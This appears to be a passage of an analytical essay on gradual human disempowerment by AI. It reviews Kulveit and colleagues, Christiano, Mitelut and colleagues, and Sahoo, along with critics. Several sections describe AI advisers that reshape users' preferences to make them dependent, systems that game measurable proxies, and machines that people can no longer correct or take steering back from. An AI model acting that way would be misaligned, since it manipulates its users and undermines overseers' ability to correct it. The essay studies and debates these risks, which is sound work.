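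They apply the same reasoning to lost skills. In their view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered, because she can still act on her values. Oberman would see a loss in the similar case of the driver who can no longer find her own way. Sharma and colleagues ask whether a person's beliefs and actions are going wrong, while Oberman asks what the person could still secure if the advice worked against her. The low rates on Claude.ai therefore don't show that few people depend on AI, or that those who do could easily stop.

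### When the advice changes what people want

Oberman leaves changes in the user's goals to future work. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that such changes make it unsafe to rely on AI that simply does what people intend. A system that seeks approval can work out what people want and provide it, but it can also lead them to want things that are easier to provide, even if it has no hostile goal and never lies. As problems become harder, changing what people want may be the simpler solution.

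People might not notice that machines are deciding for them, because feeling in control is different from being in control. According to one leading theory, the brain produces the feeling by comparing an action's expected result with its actual result. This comparison helps a person tell whether she moved her own arm or someone else moved it, but not where the idea of moving it came from.

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the argument with simulations of a person choosing 10,000 times among four options with the same average reward. When only random influences change how much she values each option, she keeps using all four. They then add an adviser that recommends whichever option it estimates she values most, and each recommendation slightly increases that option's value to her. The increase is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet she ends up choosing a single option, because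 the random influences partly cancel out while the recommendations keep reinforcing whichever option is ahead. She also collects more reward than without the adviser, so a measure based on reward alone would show an improvement.

The simulation assumes that recommendations change what people value, so it isn't evidence that they do, but it does show that a very small effect can matter if it persists. Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems should separately estimate how their advice affects people's future options and count any loss of options against the advice. They accept that nobody could calculate this fully for everyone, and suggest starting with the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

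### How persuasive AI can be

There is now good evidence that AI can change people's stated views. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

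The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after practicing against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
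|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. In the final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

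These results show what AI can do when someone instructs it to persuade, but not that the people it persuaded lost control of anything. Someone who changes her mind about a policy because she has learned new facts may be better able to vote for what she wants. The attitude ratings also came straight after the conversations, so they don't show how long the changes lasted.

### Teachers, friends and books

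Other people shape what we want, too. A girl who takes up chess because her teacher loves it has not lost control of her life, and a novel may permanently change what its readers hope for. Mitelut and colleagues grant much of this. They argue that nobody's intentions arise independently of upbringing, culture and politics, and describe openness to persuasion as a feature of human evolution rather than a failure. If so, changing someone's intentions cannot be harmful in itself. An adviser that never did so would be nearly useless, since it could not even talk someone out of taking a dangerous medicine.

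The argument therefore works only if AI differs from a teacher in some relevant way. The simulations suggest that many independent influences pull a person in different directions, while a single adviser keeps pushing the same way. This difference applies to someone who consults one assistant about everything. But it doesn't always separate AI from human influences, because a child in an isolated religious community may also hear only one view, and someone who asks several assistants may hear more views than she would from her friends.

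A better candidate for the difference is what the adviser gains by changing what people want. A good teacher wants her pupils to manage without her eventually, and a book gains nothing from its reader's dependence, though its publisher might. Oberman's approval-seeking adviser benefits directly from dependence and can adjust each message to produce more of it. Human flatterers and salesmen do this too, and people already have reason to be wary of them. The objection therefore defeats the general claim that AI is unsafe because it shapes what people want, but not the narrower worry about an adviser that benefits from its users' dependence.

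## How institutions may hand over steering

*Three impacts of machine intelligence* (Christiano, 2014) describes a world in which machines do "nearly all productive work, including management, investment, and the design of new machines". Paul Christiano expected people to find it harder and harder to control what happens in such a world. This was a much slower danger than the one Christiano, an OpenAI board member, saw in 2026, when he thought there was a reasonable chance of disaster within six months.

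Part of Christiano's reason was the number of machines people would have to supervise. If 7 billion people managed the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and every person supervised for eight hours a day, each worker would get about 29 seconds of attention a day. With 70 trillion workers, each would get about 3 seconds. He thought that the machines people left alone would come to outnumber and outperform the closely managed ones.

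Christiano argued that it would be surprising today if PepsiCo controlled 30% of all resources and used them for a mission no human cared about, because the company is a group of people legally bound to serve other people. A machine-managed company might pursue profit for its own sake. It could be useful to society along the way and still steer resources toward something people find worthless. Christiano called this part of his essay speculative, and he thought regulation was more likely to prevent this outcome than to prevent falling wages or explosive growth.

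### Getting what can be measured

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Christiano explained how automated institutions could go wrong while scoring well on their own measures. A police force, for instance, can count complaints much more easily than it can tell whether people are safe. Preventing crime reduces complaints, but so does making it hard to complain.

Human officials already exploit such gaps. Machines might do worse because easily measured goals have a much larger advantage over other goals in machine learning than they do for people, according to the summary in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, whose author doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about. A system that learns by trial and error needs a score, so it could become extremely good at reducing complaints before anyone found a way to score safety. At some point, fewer complaints would no longer mean safer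 streets.

Christiano expected the same pattern elsewhere. Investors might see their wealth grow on paper while they lost control over how it was used. Eventually, manipulation refined by trial and error would outmatch human judgment, and people could no longer correct the institutions that served them badly. He was describing a possible failure, which he thought people would more likely than not avoid.

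On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), he explained why people might be unable to reverse such changes. They would have no alternative to the system they had built, and the system could stop them. By then almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be a machine that didn't want the changes undone.

### The argument in six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turned this kind of worry into a general argument about institutions. They later presented it at a machine-learning conference under a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It has six steps:

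1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by actions such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems need human labor and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
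4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

No step in the argument requires an AI system to plot against anyone or disobey its owners. Kulveit and colleagues hold that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent the outcome.

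The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A customer who stops buying from a bakery because the bread is stale influences it explicitly. The bakers influence it too, mostly without trying. The owner has to pay them enough to live on. If he wanted to bulk out the flour with sawdust, he would need their help, and one of them might refuse or tell the newspapers. This check is a by-product of the bakery's need for their labor, so an automated bakery would lose it even if its customers kept all their current rights.

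Implicit influence is easy to overlook, and its importance is hard to judge, because no country has ever run an economy or an army without people. Perhaps customers and inspectors would catch the sawdust anyway.

| | Explicit influence | Implicit influence |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Choosing what to buy and where to invest | Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages |
| Culture | Choosing what to read, watch and pass on | Ideas need human minds to create and spread them |
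| State | Voting, petitioning, suing | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers |

### The economy

Historically, around 60% of national income has gone to labor. Workers spend most of their wages, so companies have had a reason to make things that workers want. Earlier machines replaced people in some jobs but left other jobs they could move to. The worry about AI is that it could compete with people for nearly all jobs at once, including any new ones.

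Competition can push companies to hand over steering even if none of them wants to. A company that keeps its staff while its rivals automate will charge more for the same product and lose customers. The change could also begin before the machines are ready. A hospital that expects software to read scans better than people in five years has little reason to start training radiologists today, so it will have few to fall back on by then.

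Some economists doubt that human work would disappear. *What will remain for people to do* gives three reasons why some of it would survive even if machines could do everything. It would still be efficient for people to do the tasks in which they have a comparative advantage, some customers prefer a human, and some tasks have a moral side that may call for a person.

The first reason protects jobs better than it protects wages. If a machine costs $1 an hour to run and writes ten reports in that time, and companies can get as many machines as they want, nobody will pay a person much more than ten cents for a report. The other two reasons could support good wages, but the influence that comes with the work varies a lot. If judges must be human, people keep real influence over the state, whereas a restaurant's preference for human waiters gives them much less.

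The economist Patrick Francois made a stronger case for lasting human involvement. He argued that however productive machines become, it will take people at many levels to manage the relationship between high-level human decisions and the machines that carry them out. If he is right, the third claim fails, or at least weakens, because institutions would still need human thought. Early evidence from AI companies does not favor his view, since machines already do most of the supervision of Anthropic's agents.

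### Culture and the state

Ideas and customs have always depended on people to carry them. This limits how harmful they can become, because a custom that ruins its followers tends to run short of them. The Shakers, a Christian movement that required celibacy, shrank from thousands of members to a handful.

That limit weakens if machines write the stories, recommend them and discuss them with people who are alone. An idea could then spread because it holds attention or suits the recommending software, even if the people who adopted it did badly. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to become more competitive as a companion. Individual users can come to depend on such a system, but the concern here is the combined effect, because someone who stops using an app may still live among neighbors whose views it has shaped.

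Human culture has never served people especially well, though. Foot-binding lasted for centuries in China, when only people could pass customs on. Culture's dependence on human minds rules out only the most destructive customs.

The argument about the state is the easiest to test against history. Governments need their citizens to pay taxes, fill offices and fight wars, and citizens have often gained rights in return. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Oil-rich states are a rough comparison, since a government that sells oil depends less on taxpayers. But Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive a weaker incentive to represent citizens, at least for some decades and while the state still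 needs people for things other than revenue.

A government that depends on officials and soldiers is also limited to actions that they can think of and are willing to carry out. A clerk may quietly ignore a cruel rule, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. A drone, or software that processes benefit claims, would refuse only if someone had built it to.

### How one loss could lead to another

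People who lost influence in one area would normally use their influence in another to regain it. For example, workers whose wages fell could vote for a tax on automation. The fifth claim is that this remedy weakens as well.

The companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising to resist the tax and make automation seem natural or kind. A weaker law would then let them automate more and earn more. Meanwhile, AI could give the state more influence over what citizens see and believe, which would make it harder for people who lose out to organize.

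Feedback can also work against the trend. People who lose their jobs can still vote, and a large, angry electorate might act long before companies had the power to ignore it. Much therefore depends on the order of events. If wages fall quickly while elections still determine what governments do, people will have both a reason to act and a way to do so. If employment holds up while governments slowly hand over policy, policing and public debate to machines, people might not notice the problem until they can no longer act on it. Kulveit and colleagues give a plausible account of how the feedback could work, but they don't estimate how strong it is.

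### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be comfortable and even rich, but they have little effect on what the economy produces or what the state does. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer secure what they need. Pensioners would be relatively disempowered if the state kept paying them generous pensions but ignored their opinions, and absolutely disempowered if it also stopped protecting their homes and food supply.

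A hypothetical example illustrates how a relative loss could turn into an absolute one. Suppose people receive 60 units of a country's income and the other 40 go to machine-run businesses, which reinvest it without consulting anyone. People's income grows by 2% a year and the businesses' income by 10%. After thirty years people receive 109 units, 81% more than at the start, but their share has fallen from 60% to 13%, so their loss is still only relative.

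Now suppose the businesses want land and energy for data centers, and the prices of food, housing and heating triple over the same thirty years. People's 109 units would buy about 40% less of these necessities than their 60 units did at the start, so they could struggle to heat their homes even if they could afford plenty of films and software.

Of the conditions Bales describes, relative disempowerment resembles disenfranchisement, in which people lose their say but may live well, and absolute disempowerment resembles incapacitation. Most people would mind incapacitation far more. But people who have lost their say may have no way to stop prices from rising, so disenfranchisement matters even to those who care only about their own comfort.

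### Living on property

When Kulveit posted a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Matthew Barnett argued that in an economy dominated by machines, everyone could live as many retired people do now, living well without paid work on savings, investments and pensions. People would still own land, companies and shares, and could trade them with AI systems for whatever they needed. The law would protect them. He pointed out that any individual today is far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet doesn't expect it to take his house.

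Barnett also compared humanity to the aristocrats who lost influence during the Industrial Revolution. Their share of power fell, but they weren't necessarily worse off individually, because the economy was growing.

Another reader answered that AI systems would probably manage capital better than people and so end up owning nearly all of it. If both sides start with equal wealth, and people earn 5% a year while the machines earn 10%, people will own about 9% of the total after fifty years. They will also be eleven times richer than they were, so this is again relative disempowerment. People could also hire AI systems to manage their capital, just as someone who buys an index fund gets close to the market's return without knowing anything about the companies in it. The reply therefore also has to assume that machines hold property in their own right or keep a large part of what they earn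 for their owners.

The same reader doubted that human law could bind much more capable machines, since chimpanzees could not have passed a law to keep people out of their forests. This seems to me the weaker comparison to rest on, because

 chimpanzees had no part in designing human beings, whereas people are building both the machines and the laws that the machines will meet.

The authors don't appear to have answered Barnett directly, but their paper discusses work that bears on his point. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in an essay that owning capital will not protect people from disempowerment. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have considered machines that compete with people for scarce resources, which could cause the price rises in the example above.

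The comparison with retirees is also less reassuring than it looks, because retirees live among workers who share their courts, have retired parents and expect to draw pensions themselves. Retirees also vote in large numbers. If nobody worked, the owners' income would depend on officials, police and fund managers that might all be machines, which would not expect to retire themselves. Property can keep people comfortable only as long as something enforces it, so Barnett's objection counts against absolute disempowerment only if the state keeps protecting people's property.

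### Would honest advisers prevent it?

A critic of the paper raised a different objection in an online exchange with one of its authors. If AI systems really did what their users wanted, people could ask them whether a new arrangement would take away their power, and get useful answers. Shareholders and directors who wanted to keep their power would then vote against any arrangement that would. They would not need to be public-spirited or agree with one another. They could even let AI make nearly every decision, as long as they still decided how to spend the profits.

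The author replied by describing a contest between two teams of people and AI systems. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B does the same but adds that its people must stay in charge. The author expected that if only the stronger team survives, Team A will win, but its people will no longer be in power.

The critic questioned why only one team should survive, and also thought that B's condition would put it at very little disadvantage, because B's AI could compete exactly as hard as A's while leaving the final say over resources to people. Keeping those people alive would take only a tiny fraction of the resources.

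Much of the disagreement is about whether keeping people in charge weakens a team once or every year. If B loses a fifth of its strength once, and the teams then grow at the same rate, B stays at 80% of A's size. If B loses 5% relative to A every year, it falls to about 8% of A's size after fifty years. The author's argument depends on something like the second case, which could happen if human approval always takes time. The critic expects the first, since an aligned AI could look after its people's interests without waiting for them.

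The critic also worked out a case where alignment is unsolved. Either team may start up to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely. B spends an extra month on safety, so it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, a chance of one in three. If the safety work succeeds half the time, B's people win and keep control in one case in six, compared with one in two if safety required no extra work. The critic accepted that this would be a serious danger but said it would be a failure of alignment and would not be gradual.

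The author argued that aligned AI would not be enough to keep people in control. An honest system might tell its owner that it could build a successor that would beat the competition but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. Some owners would accept. After ten such choices, if the risks were independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would be only about 35%. People can therefore lose control even when their AI advises them honestly, because each would rather take the risk than lose to a rival.

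The critic claimed only that *some* people would keep power, and said that a typical person should not find this reassuring. Even if the critic is right, those people might be very few. Steering would then pass from most people to a small group using machines. A dismissed worker might not notice the difference between this and a handover to the machines themselves, but a human could still change the goal.

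### Institutions that already steer

Corporations and bureaucracies made decisions without consulting most people long before AI. One reader of the paper thought it ignored this trend, which AI would merely continue. A co-author replied that AI differs because it removes an institution's need to keep some people healthy and content enough to run it. That need has always given those people some bargaining power.

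The reader answered that human directors, employees who can expose the company, and the law also restrain a corporation. An institution that had broken free of all of these would look much like the older picture of machines escaping human control. The author replied that the paper already accounts for these limits, since most of them depend on people running the institution, and a company without human employees has none who could expose its secrets.

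The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both think that institutions can work against people and that removing the last people from those institutions would make a difference. They dispute whether this final step counts as gradual disempowerment or ordinary misalignment, which is mostly a question of labels.

Another criticism concerns the first claim. If institutions don't serve people well now, the paper's starting point is too optimistic, and people may be less able to notice and correct a decline than it assumes. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is one piece of evidence. It compared what Americans wanted with policy outcomes on 1,779 questions from 1981 to 2002. When most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organized interests, the citizens generally lost.

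Kulveit and colleagues don't seem to have answered this criticism, but they anticipated part of it in a footnote. They claim only that present systems are aligned with people to some degree and that AI threatens this alignment, not that the systems are just or satisfy everyone. This answers the charge of complacency, but it leaves open how much institutions can decline before they lose the ability to correct themselves.

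Gilens and Page's result may even help the argument. If votes have so little effect, something else must explain why ordinary Americans have schools, roads and hospitals. One explanation is that elites also want those things, partly because they need educated and healthy workers. That need would give ordinary people implicit influence, which AI could weaken even if elections stayed as fair as they are today.

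### Using AI and losing influence

AI companies use AI heavily, and their use in 2026 is better documented than that of other firms. They are far from typical, since they sell the product and employ the people who know best how to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI say that their people still choose what to work on. This suggests that heavy use alone does not cause people to lose influence, since the loss should appear first at these companies.

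Measuring how much an institution uses AI doesn't show whether it has handed over decisions. Suppose AI drafts every contract in two offices. In the first, a manager reads each draft and rejects the bad ones. In the second, AI also sends the contracts. Only the second office has handed over the decision about which contracts to send. But if the first manager gets busier and starts approving drafts unread, that office hands over the decision too, while its measured AI use stays the same.

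Implicit influence is even harder to see in such figures, but a strike would be one test of it. If a company's programmers walked out and its work stopped, they would still have influence over the company, however much of the code AI had written. They would have lost that influence if the work carried on for months without them, even if they kept their salaries and titles.

Labor's share of income is more relevant to the argument because it measures how much of the economy's income goes to people for their work. The 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give is a historical baseline, not evidence that AI has reduced the share. Even a clear fall would not by itself show that machines were steering more, because the income that workers lose goes to owners, who are also people. A fall from 60% to 40% could mean only that shareholders had gained influence at the expense of employees. The share could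 also hold steady while a few highly paid specialists replaced a large workforce.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that go beyond adoption figures. They would measure AI's share of the economy separately from labor's and capital's, and track how many major corporate decisions AI mainly makes and how much money it spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much of what people watch and read comes mainly from AI. For the state, one proposal is to track how complex legislation has become, as a sign of whether people can still follow it. These measures would be better evidence than adoption figures, though complexity is a doubtful guide because tax codes were hard to follow well before AI was involved.

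### Governments that follow the latest crisis

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) extends the argument to how governments choose their priorities. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slower, less visible dangers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work, and the paper's title places its scenario around 2049.

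Sahoo describes three mechanisms. First, AI systems that select information that holds attention make short, emotional crises seem more urgent than structural problems, and institutions move their money toward those crises. Second, repeated emergencies wear out the institutions that could plan ahead. Economists leave when their forecasts keep getting interrupted, for example, and eventually nobody remains who could challenge an AI system's recommendations. Third, the systems keep pursuing the values people once gave them, even after people's views have changed. Each mechanism makes the next worse, and human deliberation comes to look like a wasteful delay.

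Elections and budgets would continue throughout, but representatives would approve recommendations they could not have produced or properly examined, much as the driver follows directions to a place she could no longer find alone.

Sahoo also simulated the process. In the model, human capacity falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years if governments do nothing. With standard safeguards, such as procedures for contesting an AI system's decisions, it takes 25 to 35 years. These figures follow from the equations and values Sahoo chose and are not measurements of any actual government, so the paper is best read as an argument about how a decline could happen.

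The claim that recovery becomes practically impossible is one weak point in the argument. Sahoo reasons that no institution would pay to rebuild its expertise while emergencies and AI systems competed for the same money. But voters can see a disaster that follows from neglect, and by Sahoo's own account governments fund what voters can see. A flood, for example, makes voters care about flood defenses, at least for a while. The third mechanism also assumes that nobody updates the systems' goals, although companies now replace their models every few months. An old goal could survive many replacements only if somebody kept copying it into the new models.

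Sahoo proposes deliberate inefficiency as a remedy. Governments would protect the budgets of institutions that plan ahead, so that no crisis could drain them, and would reserve some important decisions for human deliberation even when AI could decide faster. Sahoo reasons that people lose the ability to govern if they don't practice it. Limits on corporate political speech and on the movement of money would help stop a failure in the economy from spreading to politics. The losses in efficiency would recur every year, so a government that adopted these measures would be in the position of team B, and would need either rivals that accepted similar limits or a lead large enough to absorb the losses.

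## Is the concept too vague?

A research agent that picks its next experiment has little in common with a government that approves advice it cannot examine, so a critic could fairly ask whether calling both a transfer of steering explains anything. *What is optimization power, formally?* is a 2014 blog post by someone who needed a definition to think formally about AI risk. The writer checked every passage listed under the term in the index of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and found no definition. The closest was Bostrom's equation, which the writer calls empty because recalcitrance is just as vague as optimization power. Yudkowsky's measure didn't help either, since it gives no way to tell how fast AI is developing.

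One commenter replied that optimization power is a good informal concept, better than "intelligence", as long as nobody takes it too literally. That is sensible, but people who reason with an informal concept can easily slip from one meaning to another.

### From research effort to control of the world

Consider this argument:

1. Machines will soon supply most of the optimization power in AI research.
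2. Whoever has most of the optimization power decides how the future turns out.
3. Therefore machines will soon decide how the future turns out.

Line 1 uses "optimization power" in Bostrom's sense, which is about effort, and line 2 uses it in Yudkowsky's, which is about results. If we replace the phrase with its meaning in each line, the premises are that machines will do most of the work of improving AI and that whoever steers most strongly decides the future. The conclusion no longer follows, because machines can do most of the work on something without deciding what happens with it. For example, robots do most of the welding in many car factories but don't decide where people drive.

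One careful reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* admitted, after rereading it, to having thought sloppily about power and effort for years. According to this reader, we can observe a mind's power from its effects on the world without knowing how the mind works, but effort depends on details of its search method, such as the number of rounds it runs and the resources each round uses.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 post, makes a similar charge against Bostrom's use of the word "intelligence". It says he uses the word to mean the ability to do nearly all the mental tasks people do, a single quantity something like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. In the first sense, a superintelligent machine would be good at building AI, because that is one of those mental tasks. But its intelligence can grow exponentially only if intelligence is a single quantity. And the claim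 that its only goal might be to make paperclips is most plausible if intelligence is just planning skill, since a machine that could do everything people do could also evaluate whether its goals made sense.

A commenter answered that a machine could improve several abilities at once, so the argument doesn't need a single quantity. The commenter also pointed out that people with a deep grasp of literature and moral philosophy have had terrible goals. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, defends Bostrom in a similar way in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The reply notes that Bostrom calls his equations "intended for illustration only" and treats one-dimensional intelligence as a simplification.

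The three-line argument can't use that defense, because it has nothing else to connect its premises. To repair it, we have to state the missing steps:

- The machines' work produces far more capable systems, which it may not do if recalcitrance is high.
- Those systems gain enough authority and resources outside research to determine how the future turns out.
- People cannot change the systems' goals or take the authority back.

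Each of these claims needs its own evidence. If someone thought each was 80% likely given the ones before it, all three together would be about 51% likely. Alternatives raise the probability, because only one of them has to hold. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) deliberately leaves its central claim about extreme optimization loosely defined, but it separates the premises. Three must hold, along with at least one of four others. If those four were independent and each was 30% likely, the chance that at least one held would be 76%.

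### Predicting without a number

Even someone who distinguishes the two meanings can almost never calculate optimization power in Yudkowsky's bits for a real case. No measure based on utilities can meet all the conditions that seem reasonable. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* called his version "a not-very-useful concept and misleading terminology". If nobody can say how much optimization power machines have now, a forecast that they will have more seems to have no basis.

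MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far* summarizes Robin Hanson's rule against this kind of forecast, which is to avoid inventing abstractions that apply only to distant things and to make sure that the ones we use also prove useful close to home. Hanson also argued that thousands of specialists had spent decades testing models of economic growth. In *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky replied that the specialists' experience was entirely with humans, and that he wanted to know which parts of those models had evidence behind them.

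That was a fair answer to an appeal to authority, but one of Yudkowsky's own predictions shows why Hanson had a point. Yudkowsky reasoned that if an AI's self-improvement ran away at all, it would probably take either fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential operations or more than 10¹⁹, because the range between them is a fairly narrow target. At two billion operations a second, that means less than a week or more than a century. The range between gets 10% of the probability if we spread it evenly over the powers of ten from 10⁰ to 10⁴⁰, but 40% if we spread it from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰. Yudkowsky called this a naive version of his argument, and he gave no observation that favors one spread over the other.

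A claim about direction needs much less. A man whose belt has become loose can tell that he is thinner without weighing himself. Optimization power allows the same sort of comparison. If result A ranks above result B in some preference ordering, every outcome at least as good as A is also at least as good as B. An outcome at least as good as A is therefore no more likely at baseline than one at least as good as B, so A scores at least as many bits as B, whatever the probabilities are.

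Scores can be compared only if the ordering and the baseline stay the same. Suppose the driver arrives at 8:50 on an ordinary morning, when only one in eight unguided trips would get her there by then, which scores 3 bits. On a public holiday she arrives at 8:40, but the roads are empty and half of all unguided trips would do as well, so the better result scores only 1 bit.

To tell whether steering has moved from a person to a machine, we can ask how much worse the results would get without each of them. If removing the machine comes to matter more and removing the person comes to matter less, steering has moved toward the machine. Such a comparison still has to specify several things:

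- *Whose steering.* "People" might mean a company's owners, its staff or its customers, and these groups can gain or lose separately.
- *The domain.* Software may choose delivery routes and have no influence on prices.
- *The preferences.* A result that ranks high for a company may rank low for its customers.
- *The baseline.* The alternative might be people working alone, people with last year's software, or nobody doing the job at all.
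- *Whether people can reverse it.* Taking a task back in an afternoon is very different from taking it back after five years of retraining.

### Two claims rewritten

"Optimization power in AI research is passing to machines" sounds like a claim about the whole world. A version that someone could check might read: *Between February and August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic took over from its research staff more of the choosing and carrying out of steps in projects that people had assigned. By the company's own research aims, the August results were better than the same staff would have achieved without the agents, and the company could return to working without them within three months.*

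The rise in the share of work that Claude "led" is relevant only to the first sentence. To test the second, Anthropic could withdraw the agents from a randomly chosen half of its projects for a month. If judges who didn't know which projects had lost their agents thought those projects went as well as the others, that would count against the claim, because the agents would have been doing a lot of work without improving the results. If the projects instead stalled and were still behind six months later, the claim about reversal would be wrong, and the transfer would be more serious than claimed.

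For institutions, take "the state is handing over power to AI". A narrower version is: *By 2030, software will have taken over from caseworkers the decision about which claims a national benefits office pays. Its payments will follow the eligibility rules less closely than those of the 2026 caseworkers working unaided, and the office will be unable to process claims for a month without it.*

To check whether the caseworkers or the software decide, the office could slip 100 wrong recommendations into the caseworkers' files every year. If the caseworkers corrected 90 of them in 2026 but only 20 in 2030, that would support the claim. If they corrected about as many in both years, that would count against it, no matter how much of the paperwork the software did. The office could test the rest of the claim by auditing the payments and working without the software for a month.

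The preferences matter here because people disagree about what a benefits office is for. Chin and colleagues mention cases in the Netherlands in which AI wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud. An official who cared only about cutting spending might prefer a wrongful refusal to a payment, while the applicant would prefer the payment. The software might be steering well by the official's ranking.

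These comparisons do not add up to a total. If software takes over benefit claims while judges take sentencing back from an algorithm, we can't tell from the definition which way steering has moved overall. Even a clear shift towards machines is little evidence of how far the shift will go, and it may stop long before humans have no steering left.

### An argument that does without it

The concept may be unnecessary. Alex Flint, an independent researcher, tried to make the case for concern about AI with as few assumptions as possible, without relying on agents, goals or optimization. He intends the argument to hold whether AI improves quickly or slowly, and whether one system or many come to matter. It would apply even to computer emulations of human minds.

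Flint starts with systems that already shape the future of life on Earth, such as finance, courts and governments. He calls them powerful because a small change to their design can have a much larger effect on the world. All of them have people as components. A court, for example, couldn't issue a summons without judges and clerks. Google's search engine answers each query without human help, but it would stop working without the people who maintain its software, data centers and power supply. The Mars rover Curiosity can do a few things alone, but it influences the future only through the people who use its data. AI may produce the first powerful systems that don't depend on human components. Flint thinks this alone justifies paying attention to AI.

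He adds that the people inside a system generally cannot influence it or shut it down. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, argue that institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. The two views are compatible if people have influence as a group but not individually, as with a court's clerks, who could probably stop the court together but not alone.

Flint's case for *concern* begins with the claim that people, by default, use new sources of power to serve their own goals. People are also good at improving things by trial and error, from cookware to airplanes, but they have never been able to tinker with human minds in this way. Because every powerful system today includes human minds, each has parts that nobody can redesign. People could keep improving every part of a system without human components, so its power would probably grow over years or decades.

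During that time, people would gain power quickly. They might lose it to a machine after a few minutes, lose it gradually after decades, or keep it forever. Flint argues that the gain is dangerous in all these cases. Human power has grown enormously over the past few thousand years, and in his view existential risk has grown as a result. He compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly gets vast wealth and the ability to remake the world. Usually this would not go well, though it might if the power came more slowly, as he grew wiser.

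Flint then doubts that humanity is already handling the problem. When he wrote, companies seemed to be releasing machine learning systems exactly as fast as ordinary economic incentives would lead them to, and it would be a strange coincidence if that were also the wisest pace. Finally, he argues that something can probably be done, because there are so many possible actions that only an extremely strong argument could show that none of them would help.

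A commenter rejected the historical premise, arguing that only nuclear and biological weapons might have raised existential risk, and doubted that nuclear weapons could end humanity. That leaves perhaps one case, too few to support a general rule, and its danger doesn't seem to have come from the speed of its development. In the commenter's view, most technologies reduce existential risk because they give people more ways to survive something like a meteor impact.

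Flint answered that when humanity coordinates badly, dangerous technology creates existential risk, and even developing the precursors of a weapon raises it. The commenter thought this was circular, because Michael Faraday's nineteenth-century discoveries may have helped make AI possible, but only someone who already believed that AI was dangerous would say they increased the risk. Flint replied that existential risk always concerns a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, and that people consider bioweapons a risk even though they have never caused one.

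Flint is right that a lack of past catastrophes doesn't prove a lack of past risk, but this doesn't establish the trend he needs. He had promised to leave AI out of the history to avoid circularity, and without AI the evidence comes mainly from weapons of the past century. A weaker premise might serve him nearly as well. People can now kill far more of each other than they could in 1900, and it is hard to argue that their ability to coordinate has grown as much.

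Even if Flint's argument succeeds, it has a limited purpose. A reader who planned to summarize it for a newsletter thought it basically worked, but only as a reason to look into AI risk. Particular remedies need much more specific arguments, and the idea of steering is more useful there. For example, one government might use AI to catch tax evaders, while another can no longer overrule its tax software. Both have a powerful new system, but the first may need limits on what its officials can do, while the second needs officials who can still do the work themselves.

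### Is "loss of control" any clearer?

Chin and colleagues complain that people who write about loss of control often don't say what control is, and so may be trying to solve an undefined problem. They quote a 2025 definition of loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. This describes what goes wrong with the AI, but not what people have lost. Another paper they cite discusses the lack of a usable definition and proposes classifying cases by severity and persistence, but it doesn't define control either.

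Chin and colleagues add that writers often fail to distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to influence the world, and imply that one leads to the other without showing how. The three-line argument has the same gap. A company could lose control of an AI agent that then did nothing important, and a town could lose its say over local jobs to software that obeyed its owners perfectly.

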